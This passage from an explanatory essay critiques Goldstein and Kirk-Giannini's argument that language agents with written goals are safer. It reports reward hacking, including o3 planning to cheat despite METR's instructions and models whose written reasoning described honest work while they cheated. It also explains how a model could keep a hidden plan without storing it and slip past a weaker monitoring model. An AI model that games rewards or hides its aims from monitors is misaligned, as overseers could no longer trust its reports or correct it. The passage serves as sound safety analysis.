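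According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, written goals help with three problems. The first is rewarding the wrong thing. Researchers once trained an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. People could simply tell a language agent to stack them. The second is learning the wrong goal from a good reward, as when an agent trained to open chests starts collecting keys for their own sake. People can tell a language agent that keys are only useful for opening chests. The third is that networks are hard to interpret, whereas people can read a language agent's plans and stop any that are dangerous.

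They illustrate the effect by revising an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which implies a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of a highly capable AI:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

If language agents cut the first and third factors tenfold and halve the second, the result is about 0.05%. With smaller reductions, it is about 1.9%. The arithmetic illustrates the combined effect of several improvements, but the size of each improvement is a guess.

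Later experiments have weakened parts of the argument. GPT-OSS-20B took detours for useless keys, and o3 planned to cheat despite METR's instructions. Both models had clear written goals, so something else also influenced what they did.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that a future model might have aims of its own and hide them in its plans. They reply that the model wouldn't know its answers were controlling an agent. Its weights also wouldn't change during use, so a long-term plan would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

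The first part of this reply no longer holds for typical agents, because their prompts describe the tools they can use. Even without such a description, a prompt that lists several failed ideas would be evidence that the model is running in a loop. The second part also has a gap, because a model that reaches the same hidden plan whenever it reads similar notes doesn't need to store that plan. Fixed weights make this easier, since the same model reads the notes each time.

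They also suggest having a weaker, more trusted model check each plan before the agent acts. This could catch openly dangerous plans but would be less useful against plans that look harmless. In some of the reward-hacking experiments described earlier, models cheated while their written reasoning described an honest solution.

The underlying model may also interpret the written goal differently from the person who wrote it, even if it has no hidden aim. A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's post asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture, and what happens when the world changes in ways the model's training didn't cover. "Keep delivery costs low" doesn't specify whether drivers may skip breaks, so the model has to fill that in from its training. Models can also treat the same edited goal differently, as they did in the investment simulation, although someone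 who read only the prompt would have expected them all to behave the same way.
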